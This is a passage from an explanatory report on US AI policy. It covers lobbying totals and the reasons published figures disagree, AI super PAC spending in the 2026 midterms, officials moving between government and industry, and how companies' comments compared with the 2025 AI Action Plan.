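Each 2025 estimate is the company's annual total minus the quarters with known figures, divided evenly among the remaining quarters, so the estimates hide any swings between those quarters. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives the annual totals for Meta ($26.29 million), Google's parent Alphabet ($13.10 million), Microsoft ($9.36 million) and Nvidia ($4.9 million). Anthropic's total was $3.1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and OpenAI's was just under $3 million, according to Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Microsoft's figure for early 2026 is calculated from the 13 percent rise that The Next Web's *OpenAI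 and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reported for the following quarter. The ranges for Google and Microsoft in the last row are the usual levels given in UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

SpaceX has no column because its total would combine lobbying on AI with lobbying on rockets and satellites. X, the social network in the same corporate group as xAI, reported spending $190,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

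Meta spent the most on lobbying, but it may not have lobbied most about AI, because the totals cover other issues too. Axios (2025) reported that Meta spent $8 million in early 2025, while it faced a federal antitrust case. Meta has since listed children's online safety, privacy and energy alongside AI in its filings. Google and Microsoft also lobby on tax, trade and copyright. Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals relate more closely to AI, but also cover data centres, health care and copyright.

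Anthropic reported spending $100,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2024, according to LegiList, a site that compiles the filings, and about $2.1 million in the third quarter of 2026. The largest jump of the past two years came in the first quarter of 2026, when spending roughly doubled from the previous quarter. That was the quarter of its dispute with the Pentagon, and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) noted that the company listed defence procurement and supply chain risk among its lobbying issues. The government had not yet restricted any of Anthropic's models.

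After the June directive, Anthropic's lobbying spending rose by only 7 percent from one quarter to the next. OpenAI's rose by more than 25 percent over the same months, after officials had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6.

The timing is some evidence that companies lobby more because officials pressure them. But Anthropic was also growing fast and could afford more, and the three lobbyists it listed as new in early 2026 may have been part of an older plan. Meta's quarterly totals move by a million dollars or more with no obvious link to model releases, so small changes in the other columns deserve little weight.

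### Why published totals disagree

The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's lobbying at $1.1 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, down from $1.18 million in the third. Another press report gave $1.1 million as a monthly figure for late 2025, which cannot be right, because three such months would come to $3.3 million, more than the company reported for the whole year. The Examiner's figures are higher than those in Anthropic's own filings, probably because they include the reports of outside lobbying firms. They include $210,000 for 2023, before Anthropic began filing for itself.

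The most widely reported figure for the third quarter of 2026 also differs from the companies' filings. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 61 percent on a year earlier. The three companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million.

Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods. A company may count its expenses by the lobbying law's definitions, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, or by the tax code's, as Nvidia does. This difference makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the others, but it cannot explain why the three published numbers add up to less than their reported total. POGO more likely included outside firms' reports. If the companies' own totals already include what they paid those firms, as the disclosure rules intend,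 the $7.5 million includes some of the money twice.

Spending totals also depend on which legal entities an analyst counts. Issue One puts Alphabet's spending in the second quarter of 2026 at $5.3 million, compared with $3.57 million in the filing that most press reports use for Google. Axios (2025) reported that OpenAI's nonprofit parent disclosed $150,000 in a separate filing for the second quarter of 2025, on top of the $620,000 in the table.

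### Lobbyists, outside firms and trade associations

Issue One counted 324 lobbyists paid by Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported 307 for the first quarter. Alphabet's number rose from 88 to 111, while Meta's stayed at 86. Anthropic named seven people in its own second-quarter report and hired others through outside firms.

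Anthropic had paid those firms about $1 million by late 2025, according to Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying. Aquia Group had received $620,000 since March 2023, Tower 19 $220,000, and Continental Strategy, which Anthropic hired in May 2025, $180,000. Anthropic later hired Fierce Government Relations, which assigned six lobbyists to the account. OpenAI paid DLA Piper, Akin Gump and Miller Strategies nearly $2 million in total between 2023 and 2025, according to Ithildin, an anonymous online dossier.

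Of the 324 lobbyists, 31 worked for firms that represented at least two of the six companies, so the same person may lobby for competitors. The firms also have other clients in the industry. BGR Group, which described industry pressure for a shorter testing window in its account of the June order, works for Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

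Counts of all "AI lobbyists" are much larger and less useful here. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found in *Generative Influence* (2026) that more than 3,500 people lobbied on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. It counted anyone whose disclosure mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres, so a lobbyist who sought a hospital subsidy and mentioned AI in passing counts the same as one who worked only on AI.

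Trade associations lobby for groups of companies and file their own reports. In the second quarter of 2026, the technology group TechNet reported spending $440,000 and NetChoice reported $60,000. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 in the first quarter, more than three times its figure from a year earlier. These sums are small, but an association can press for something that one of its members would rather not request under its own name. The association lists the issue and the institutions it lobbied, but outsiders cannot see which members pushed for it.

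### Lobbying as a share of revenue

Anthropic spent $2.11 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 of revenue. A securities filing of November 2 put its revenue for the quarter at $17 billion. Carter (2026), in *Anthropic files IPO to take company public*, reported in October that the company had filed to sell shares to the public, which requires it to publish its finances.

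A year earlier, Anthropic had spent $1.01 million on lobbying, or about 0.07 percent of its $1.4 billion revenue. Its lobbying spending doubled over the year while its revenue grew about twelvefold, so lobbying's share of revenue fell by more than four-fifths, even though headlines about record spending are accurate.

A government decision about a release could affect far more money than the company spends on lobbying. One percent of one day's revenue in that quarter was about $1.8 million, close to the lobbying budget for the whole quarter. If losing a model for 19 days reduced revenue over that time by one percent, the company would lose about $35 million. The actual cost of the June shutdown could be higher or lower, since some customers will have switched to other Claude models and others may have left. Even so, Kang's study of energy companies would suggest that Anthropic could rationally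 pay for lobbying that had only a slight chance of preventing one such order.

The small share of revenue that companies spend on lobbying doesn't show that lobbying has little effect. A company needs only a few people to reach the officials who decide on releases, and hiring more lobbyists would not necessarily get it more meetings with them.

### What the filings leave out

Companies do not have to report which side they took. Anthropic's filing for the second quarter of 2025 listed the AI provisions of the budget reconciliation bill, which then included the moratorium on state AI laws. A company that supported the provisions could have listed them in the same words. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against the provisions, and that this had angered White House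 staff.

Nobody can use lobbying filings to test claims like "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, said this to POGO, whose own article notes that companies' positions vary. Industry totals combine Anthropic's spending with that of companies that oppose the statutory power over model releases that Anthropic has asked for. Some of the money spent on AI lobbying also comes from opponents of the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants copyright protection against them, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government.

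The forms also don't divide spending by issue. Bloomberg Government's figure of almost $130 million for AI work by lobbying firms in 2025 includes fees for other subjects in the same reports, since firms don't have to itemise them. Anthropic's $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026 covered chip exports, child safety and energy as well as any lobbying about Fable 5. *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, a PYMNTS summary of a Financial Times article, cites people in the field who say rules on testing advanced models are among the subjects behind the rise in spending, but the filings cannot show how much those rules contributed.

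Paid advice on influencing officials can also fall outside the Act. Bloomberg Government gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence AI company that uses the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners to shape its message on AI. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so neither company has to disclose the fees. The quarterly totals also leave out executives' calls to the president and donations to super PACs, either of which may affect a release decision more than a lobbyist's visit to a congressional office.

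A filing records that lobbyists contacted the government, but not what officials did next. Anthropic's lobbyists contacted the Commerce Department in the same quarter that the department shut down Anthropic's models, and the filing would look the same whether those contacts provoked the shutdown order, softened it or made no difference.

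## Election money, hiring and personal access to officials

OpenAI reported spending $3.75 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $50 million to political groups over the 2026 election cycle, mostly on the Republican side, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler). AI companies also recruit former officials, and their chief executives meet the US president in person.

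Election money is easier to trace than hiring or personal access, because super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). But a super PAC can take money from a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. Federal law bars government contractors from giving to federal campaigns or super PACs. The ban doesn't cover personal gifts from their executives and investors, or gifts in state elections. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all won Pentagon contracts in 2025, which may help explain why so much of the money came from executives and investors.

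### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm holds a large stake in OpenAI, gave the network $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Brockmans gave another $25 million. OpenAI stresses its independence from the network, but the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) cites reports that the company's global policy chief helped conceive the network.

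The network's ads seldom discuss AI. One of the first praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump conservative" and alluded to AI only in a phrase about investment in American technology (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In spring 2026 the network spent $1.4 million on Gober and three other Texas Republicans, all of whom won their primaries or reached a run-off, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

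Leading the Future's biggest fight was against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. The group spent more than $8.1 million to keep him out of Congress, and the rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23. The industry's money may have contributed to his defeat, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supports regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

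After that race, both networks mostly stayed out of close contests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed FEC records in late October and found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The main exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future's Republican arm and a linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network also backed Republicans who lost House races in Montana and North Carolina.

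Of the 48 candidates it supported, 41 won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report written while two of the races were still undecided. Many of the 48 were in safe seats. If 40 of them each had a 95 percent chance of winning and the other eight had an even chance, about 42 would have been expected to win without any help.

### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

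Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. It consists of the nonprofit Public First Action and linked super PACs for each party. Anthropic (2026) gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and listed the policies it hoped to advance, including transparency rules for the most powerful models and no federal override of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and called for further measures, including a way for governments to "slow or block" the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

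Many news reports treated the first gift as campaign money. In *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, Birnbaum wrote that it would strengthen the fight against Leading the Future in congressional races. Two months later, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had forbidden using the gift for that purpose. The company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on contractors' donations. Transformer argued that the ambiguity had helped Public First, because politicians and other donors believed a rich company was behind its election spending.

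The restriction doesn't fully separate Anthropic's money from elections. A nonprofit of this type may not make election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election work must be less than half of its spending. If Anthropic pays for $40 million of public education, the group can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on campaigns and stay within that limit. The group can also run advertisements that praise a politician's record on AI without asking for votes.

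Those other donors are mostly anonymous. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by June 30, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about $60 million came from others. A quarter of the total arrived in the last ten days of June, around the time of Bores's defeat.

Anthropic's staff also gave their own money. Amodei gave $1 million to a Public First super PAC, according to FEC filings reported in Baeza Garcia (2026), *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Other employees gave $2.15 million in the same quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. These gifts had no restriction like the one on the company's money.

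Public First said it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Several of the Republicans it backed lost. It also spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI, win a close primary.

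The two networks' reported spending totals about $117 million, but the writer Molly White's tracker shows $79 million across 68 House and Senate races. The larger sum probably includes state races and issue ads.

### Meta's committees and the companies' own PACs

Meta spent its election money on state politics, mainly because it feared a patchwork of state AI laws. It committed $65 million to four super PACs, including one for Republicans and one for Democrats, and began with races in Texas and Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), citing a New York Times article, reports that the committees had refunded $25 million by mid-October. State legislators do not decide federal policy on releasing models, so this money can affect it only indirectly.

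Meta also has an ordinary corporate PAC, which collects limited donations from employees and gives small sums directly to candidates. It gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, an average of about $4,500, split almost evenly between the parties, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc.: PAC contributions to Congress*. Anthropic set up a PAC of this kind in April 2026. Federal law caps each employee's donation to it at $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

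### Gifts to the president's causes

Companies and executives have also given to projects that matter to Trump personally. Meta gave $5 million towards the new White House ballroom. Meta said at the time that it had given $1 million to the 2025 inauguration, though Anastasakos attributes that gift to Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive. Google gave the inauguration $1 million, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally gave the same amount. The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC.

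Legal settlements are harder to classify, because a company may settle out of fear of losing in court or to gain the president's goodwill. In September 2025, Google's YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension from the platform, and $22 million of that went towards the White House ballroom.

| Company | Gifts by the company | Gifts by its executives or staff |
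|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $40 million to Public First Action, not for elections | Amodei $1 million; other staff $2.15 million in one quarter |
| OpenAI | None reported to Leading the Future | The Brockmans $50 million; Altman $1 million |
| Meta | $65 million to state committees, $25 million of it refunded; $5 million to the ballroom; $1 million to the inauguration | – |
| Google | $1 million to the inauguration; $22 million to the ballroom through the settlement | – |
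| SpaceX | – | Elon Musk, more than $445 million |

The table lists only the gifts mentioned here. Musk's total comes from The Straits Times' *US midterms*, which published Bloomberg's count of FEC filings. He spent $205 million of that total on a failed attempt to win Ken Paxton a Texas Senate seat. Musk also has interests in rockets, cars, satellites and many political issues besides AI, so his donations cannot be read as payments for AI policy.

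Despite Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc., OpenAI came under federal pressure over the release of GPT-5.6, which had a restricted rollout in the summer. Officials might have been stricter without the gift, but there is no way to know.

### People who moved between government and companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all recruited people who held senior posts in Washington, and the Trump administration took several of its AI officials from the technology industry.

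| Person | Government post | Industry role |
|---|---|---|
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Adviser in the Obama White House; later a California Supreme Court justice | Joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2026 |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term | Joined Anthropic's board in 2026 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology official on Biden's National Security Council | Leads national security policy at Anthropic |
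| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA until 2024 | Joined OpenAI's board in 2024 |
| Jessica Schumer | Council of Economic Advisers under Obama | Hired by OpenAI in 2026 |
| Dina Powell McCormick | Deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term | Senior executive at Meta since 2026 |
| David Sacks | White House AI adviser until March 2026 | Venture capitalist before and after |
| Sriram Krishnan | White House AI adviser | Formerly a partner at Andreessen Horowitz |
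| Michael Kratsios | Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy | Formerly an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers |

Cuéllar's appointment shows why such a list is weak evidence of lobbying. He joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board and does not represent the company in Washington. He also had expertise that any AI company might want, since he had helped lead the expert group whose 2025 report informed California's SB 53. But he and Liddell between them know senior people in both parties, and Anthropic appointed them during its dispute with the Pentagon.

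Two of the other people named run or used to run offices that help decide which models the June order covers. Nakasone led the NSA until shortly before he joined OpenAI's board, and Kratsios runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Neither fact shows favouritism. Federal law restricts former senior officials from lobbying their old departments for a year or more, but they may advise a company privately on whom to approach and how.

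OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, whose father Chuck leads the Senate Democrats, according to Segye Ilbo's *트럼프와 밀착했다 후폭풍 맞은 빅테크…공화당도 "거리두자*, a Korean summary of a Financial Times article on how AI companies responded to the midterms. The timing fits research on lobbyists' careers, which found that clients paid for ties to people in power. She also has long policy experience, so OpenAI could have wanted her for both reasons.

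### Dinners, lunches and telephone calls

The president's contacts with AI executives are mostly informal, and the public usually learns of them from photographs or unnamed officials. Trump gave a dinner for technology leaders in September 2025 and a lunch on September 29, 2026, with guests including Musk, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Tan, Griffith and Schleifer write in *Tech billionaires face tricky political waters after Democratic sweep* that for two years the industry's leaders found it easy to get what they wanted. The clearest example came in May 2026, when Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg called Trump shortly before he put off signing an order on frontier models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks, who had left his government post in March, attended official briefings on the draft that same week.

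Meta has cultivated officials more openly than its competitors. *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, describes how Powell McCormick spent a year promoting the company's interests in Washington. In June, on Trump's birthday weekend, Meta announced that it was donating smart glasses to blind veterans. After the midterms, it took a group including two prominent Democrats, Governor Wes Moore and Senator Raphael Warnock, to see veterans use the glasses.

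### Whether the money changed votes or positions

Nobody has yet tested whether AI money changed a vote on releasing models, because Congress has not passed or rejected a law on the subject and the members elected in November take office on January 3, 2027. Older research suggests the effect may be small. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies in 2003 and found that in roughly three out of four cases, donations had no significant effect on how members voted or had the opposite effect from the one expected.

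Donations may help secure meetings with officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) ran an experiment in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. When the request identified the supporters as donors, senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend. A meeting is only a first step towards changing policy, but it could be the most useful thing a company can buy while its model is under review.

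Candidates backed by the AI networks have since taken different positions on AI policy. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support, stressed innovation and competitiveness, but he may already have held that view.

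Leading the Future also supported Representative Jay Obernolte in his June primary, praising "proven legislative champions" on AI, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. A month later he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which combines the preemption the network wants with a federal power to suspend dangerous models. The network chose him because of his record, so the bill's contents cannot show that its money influenced him. Leading the Future also backed Kevin Hern, a Senate candidate in Oklahoma, whom CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* lists among the candidates supported by Public First's committees.

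The strongest evidence that the spending did not sway voters is that polls moved against the industry as its spending rose. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned that AI could destroy humanity, found that 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block those that threaten national security. An advocacy group may word its poll questions to favour its position, but Gallup had found in September 2025 that 80 percent of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

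These majorities did not determine policy either. Trump signed the June order less than two weeks after the Institute published its poll, and testing stayed voluntary. Voters who favour testing may not choose a candidate based on that issue, and campaign arguments in 2026 were more often about data centres, jobs and electricity bills.

Money may have its greatest effect on bills that never come to a vote. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A network that opposes any new safety law can succeed by persuading a minority of senators, while Public First needs a coalition in both chambers and a president willing to sign to pass one.

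### The companies' defence and their critics

Hunt defended Leading the Future's spending as support for a national framework that would protect consumers "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Anthropic said in February that "vast resources" had gone to opponents of AI safeguards and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". It argued that good governance would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

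Critics of Leading the Future object that so few people supply its money. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, quoted in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, called them a "really small group of people" and predicted that the spending would pay off in the new Congress. According to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*, Demand Progress, a progressive group that built a public tracker of the network's spending from FEC filings, accuses AI executives of trying to kill any safeguards. The network says it supports some rules for children's safety and privacy, so the accusation overstates its declared position. But it opposes state regulation, and its affiliated nonprofit has urged Congress to override state AI laws.

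Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture and call Amodei a hypocrite for warning of dangers while building stronger models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). Anthropic says its concern is sincere, and its donations are consistent with either view.

Michael Beckel of Issue One told NPR that such spending shapes "who is at the table" when Congress writes new laws (KIOS, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, 2026). His criticism applies to both networks. Although their aims are opposed, both promote AI and draw on technology fortunes, so a candidate with doubts about the industry as a whole may have no comparable backer.

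Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested over the Bores race. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### After the Democratic victory

Democrats won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). From January they can call hearings, issue subpoenas and set the legislative agenda. The law firm expects them to ask how companies test models before release. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release. The article also describes a federal law that overrides state AI rules as far less likely than before.

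Companies began to adjust before the midterm elections. Joel Kaplan, Meta's Republican policy chief, announced his departure in October (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections*). Days before the election, Meta brought in executives with ties to both parties (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta hires bipartisan political team*), and it has hired the Democratic strategist Adrienne Elrod. Some Meta employees now think Powell McCormick's work catered too much to Trump.

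OpenAI changed its message as well as its staff. Since August, it had been preparing proposals for the weeks after the election, including mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, calls these safeguards "speed limits". He told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that the models' rapidly advancing abilities made the proposals urgent. That may be true, but the company also planned to court Democrats and future presidential candidates, and it has not yet had to choose between its proposal and a stricter bill.

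Leading the Future says it will keep spending for the 2028 elections, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. It ended the 2026 cycle with just over $20 million. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, had already distanced himself from the group in October and started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and his party.

The Democrats' majorities are too small to end a filibuster, which takes 60 senators, or to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses. Trump remains in charge of export controls, federal purchasing and the June order's testing framework until January 2029. A company that plans to release a frontier model in 2027 will therefore have to prepare for hostile questions in Congress while depending on the White House.

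## Company requests compared with the resulting policies

Lobbying filings show which subjects a company raised, but not what it wanted. Companies state their requests when they write to the government, so a researcher can compare each request with the policy that followed. The best case for this comparison is the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy, which the White House published on July 23, 2025. The Office of Science and Technology Policy had invited comments on February 6, according to NITRD, the federal coordinating office that collected them. More than 10,000 arrived, including comments from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

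### What a match can show

A company's request may match the resulting policy because officials already agreed with the company, or because the company guessed what officials wanted and asked for that. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match one group's preferences without that establishing regulatory capture.

The administration had promised light regulation before companies asked for it in March. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris on February 11 that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". In the call for comments, officials asked for ways to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation.

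Some companies also chose their words to suit the audience. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* found that Meta never used the word "safety" and that Anthropic used it only when referring to the AI Safety Institute, the Biden-era body that tested models. Anthropic presented its worries about dangerous models as national security concerns. The requests were mostly older than this wording. OpenAI wrote that its proposals came from, or updated, a policy paper it had published in January. Platformer noted that OpenAI and Meta cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek became famous.

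A match between a company's request and the plan is stronger evidence of influence when the matching detail is unusual. For example, if a popular idea had a 60 percent chance of entering the plan without the request and an 80 percent chance with it, the request would make its inclusion only 1.3 times as likely. If an obscure detail had chances of 2 and 20 percent, the request would make its inclusion ten times as likely.

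### What the companies asked for

Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, observed that the largest companies did not all want the same things. They came closest to agreement on testing. OpenAI (2025) proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership, run by the Commerce Department through a single "front door", perhaps a reworked AI Safety Institute. Participating companies would get classified intelligence on threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from some state laws. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google also asked for voluntary evaluations. It wanted other countries to accept test results from a developer's home government, so that the developer would not have to repeat the tests in each market.

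Anthropic (2025) asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and give its testers classified computing facilities. It added that developers should "ultimately" have to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks to national security. Its immediate request was for the capacity to gather that evidence, so even Anthropic, the company most open to regulation, did not ask for a testing law in 2025.

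The companies disagreed most about export controls. OpenAI wanted to keep the Biden administration's three tiers of countries but move more countries into the top tier and drop caps on their computing power. Google complained that the tier system burdened American cloud providers disproportionately. Anthropic wanted Commerce to block sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to fall within the existing limits. It also wanted to restrict exports of certain model weights and to lower the number of chips that buyers in middle-tier countries could order without review, then 1,700 Nvidia H100s worth about $40 million.

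Meta devoted most of its submission to open models, whose weights anyone can download. It told the White House that export controls on them would take the United States out of the race and let Chinese companies set the standard, according to Platformer. Meta had more to lose from such controls than its competitors because it gave its models away while they sold access to theirs.

OpenAI and Google both asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills that year and acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress. Preemption was not among Anthropic's main requests. On liability, Google argued that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", because they often cannot see how customers use a model. OpenAI wanted liability protection for companies that joined its voluntary scheme,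 which would have given them a reason to accept testing.

### What the Action Plan contained

The plan recommends actions for federal agencies but is not a law or regulation, and the White House did not have to explain which comments it had used. The table compares the companies' requests with the copy of the plan in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains | Result |
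|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal testing for national security risks | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | CAISI to evaluate frontier systems in partnership with developers | Adopted |
| A duty to test, if evidence of critical risk emerges | Anthropic | No duty | Absent |
| No export controls on open models | Meta | Support for open models, and no such controls | Adopted |
| Export limits on certain model weights | Anthropic | No such limits | Absent |
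| A block on H20 sales to China | Anthropic | No mention of the H20 | Absent |
| A stronger Commerce export-control bureau | Anthropic, Google | A new enforcement effort with intelligence agencies, but no promise of money | Partly adopted |
| Preemption of state frontier-model laws | OpenAI, Google | Possible loss of federal funds for states with burdensome rules | Partly adopted |
| Protection from liability | OpenAI, Google | Only a review of past Federal Trade Commission cases | Absent |

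The White House adopted requests that fit its existing policy and that it could act on alone. Preemption and liability protection needed Congress, and a testing requirement would have contradicted the administration's promise to remove rules. The same pattern would be likely even if no official had read the companies' submissions.

Some details of the plan match the companies' requests more closely. OpenAI asked the government to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", and the plan directs CAISI to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. Anthropic asked the government to make foreign AI development a top intelligence priority, and the plan directs agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects. Anthropic also wanted a channel for sharing threat information, modelled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers that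 serve industries such as banking. The plan creates one for AI, but it serves operators of critical infrastructure rather than AI labs.

All of these ideas are common in security policy, and the companies were not the only commenters who could have supplied similar language. Just Security also lists several think tanks that study national security and technology, and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government.

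The decision most likely to show company influence came in June 2025, seven weeks before the plan, when the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. This closely resembles the "front door" that OpenAI had proposed, and a policy of deregulation did not require it, since officials could have abolished the institute. But Anthropic had also asked them to keep it, Google wanted Commerce to lead on evaluations, and the institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' shared support may have mattered more than any one submission.

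The White House could also grant a request by leaving something out. Google had urged the government to oppose mandatory disclosures that would expose trade secrets, and the plan requires no disclosure from developers. On the day of publication, Anthropic wrote that it would have liked the plan to do more on transparency, and called for public reporting on safety tests. It also wrote that many of the recommendations "reflect" its own submission, including those on federal purchasing and energy. This is weak evidence that its submission changed anything, because a company has good reason to present itself as aligned with the White House.

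Anthropic's request for restrictions on the H20 chip was met for only about three months. Trump officials had discussed restricting the chip before Anthropic wrote, and in April 2025 Commerce began to require licences for sales to China. The administration reversed course in July, about a week before the plan appeared. Anthropic objected that the chip would make up for China's shortage of computing power. A researcher would have credited Anthropic with a success in May but recorded a failure in August.

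Copyright is the clearest case of a shared request that the plan does not address. OpenAI, Google and Meta all wanted the government to protect training on copyrighted material, and Meta wanted Trump to declare it legal by executive order. More than 400 people in the film industry signed a letter against this. Platformer's prediction in March that technology companies would get much of what they asked for was fairly accurate on regulation but not on copyright.

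The plan's most important sentence on releases leaves the decision on "whether and how to release an open or closed model" fundamentally to the developer, which every company could welcome. Less than eleven months later, Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the June order invited developers to give the government early access to theirs. Because the plan was not binding, a company that had won favourable wording in it could not rely on that wording once officials became worried about a particular model.

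### The argument from competition with China

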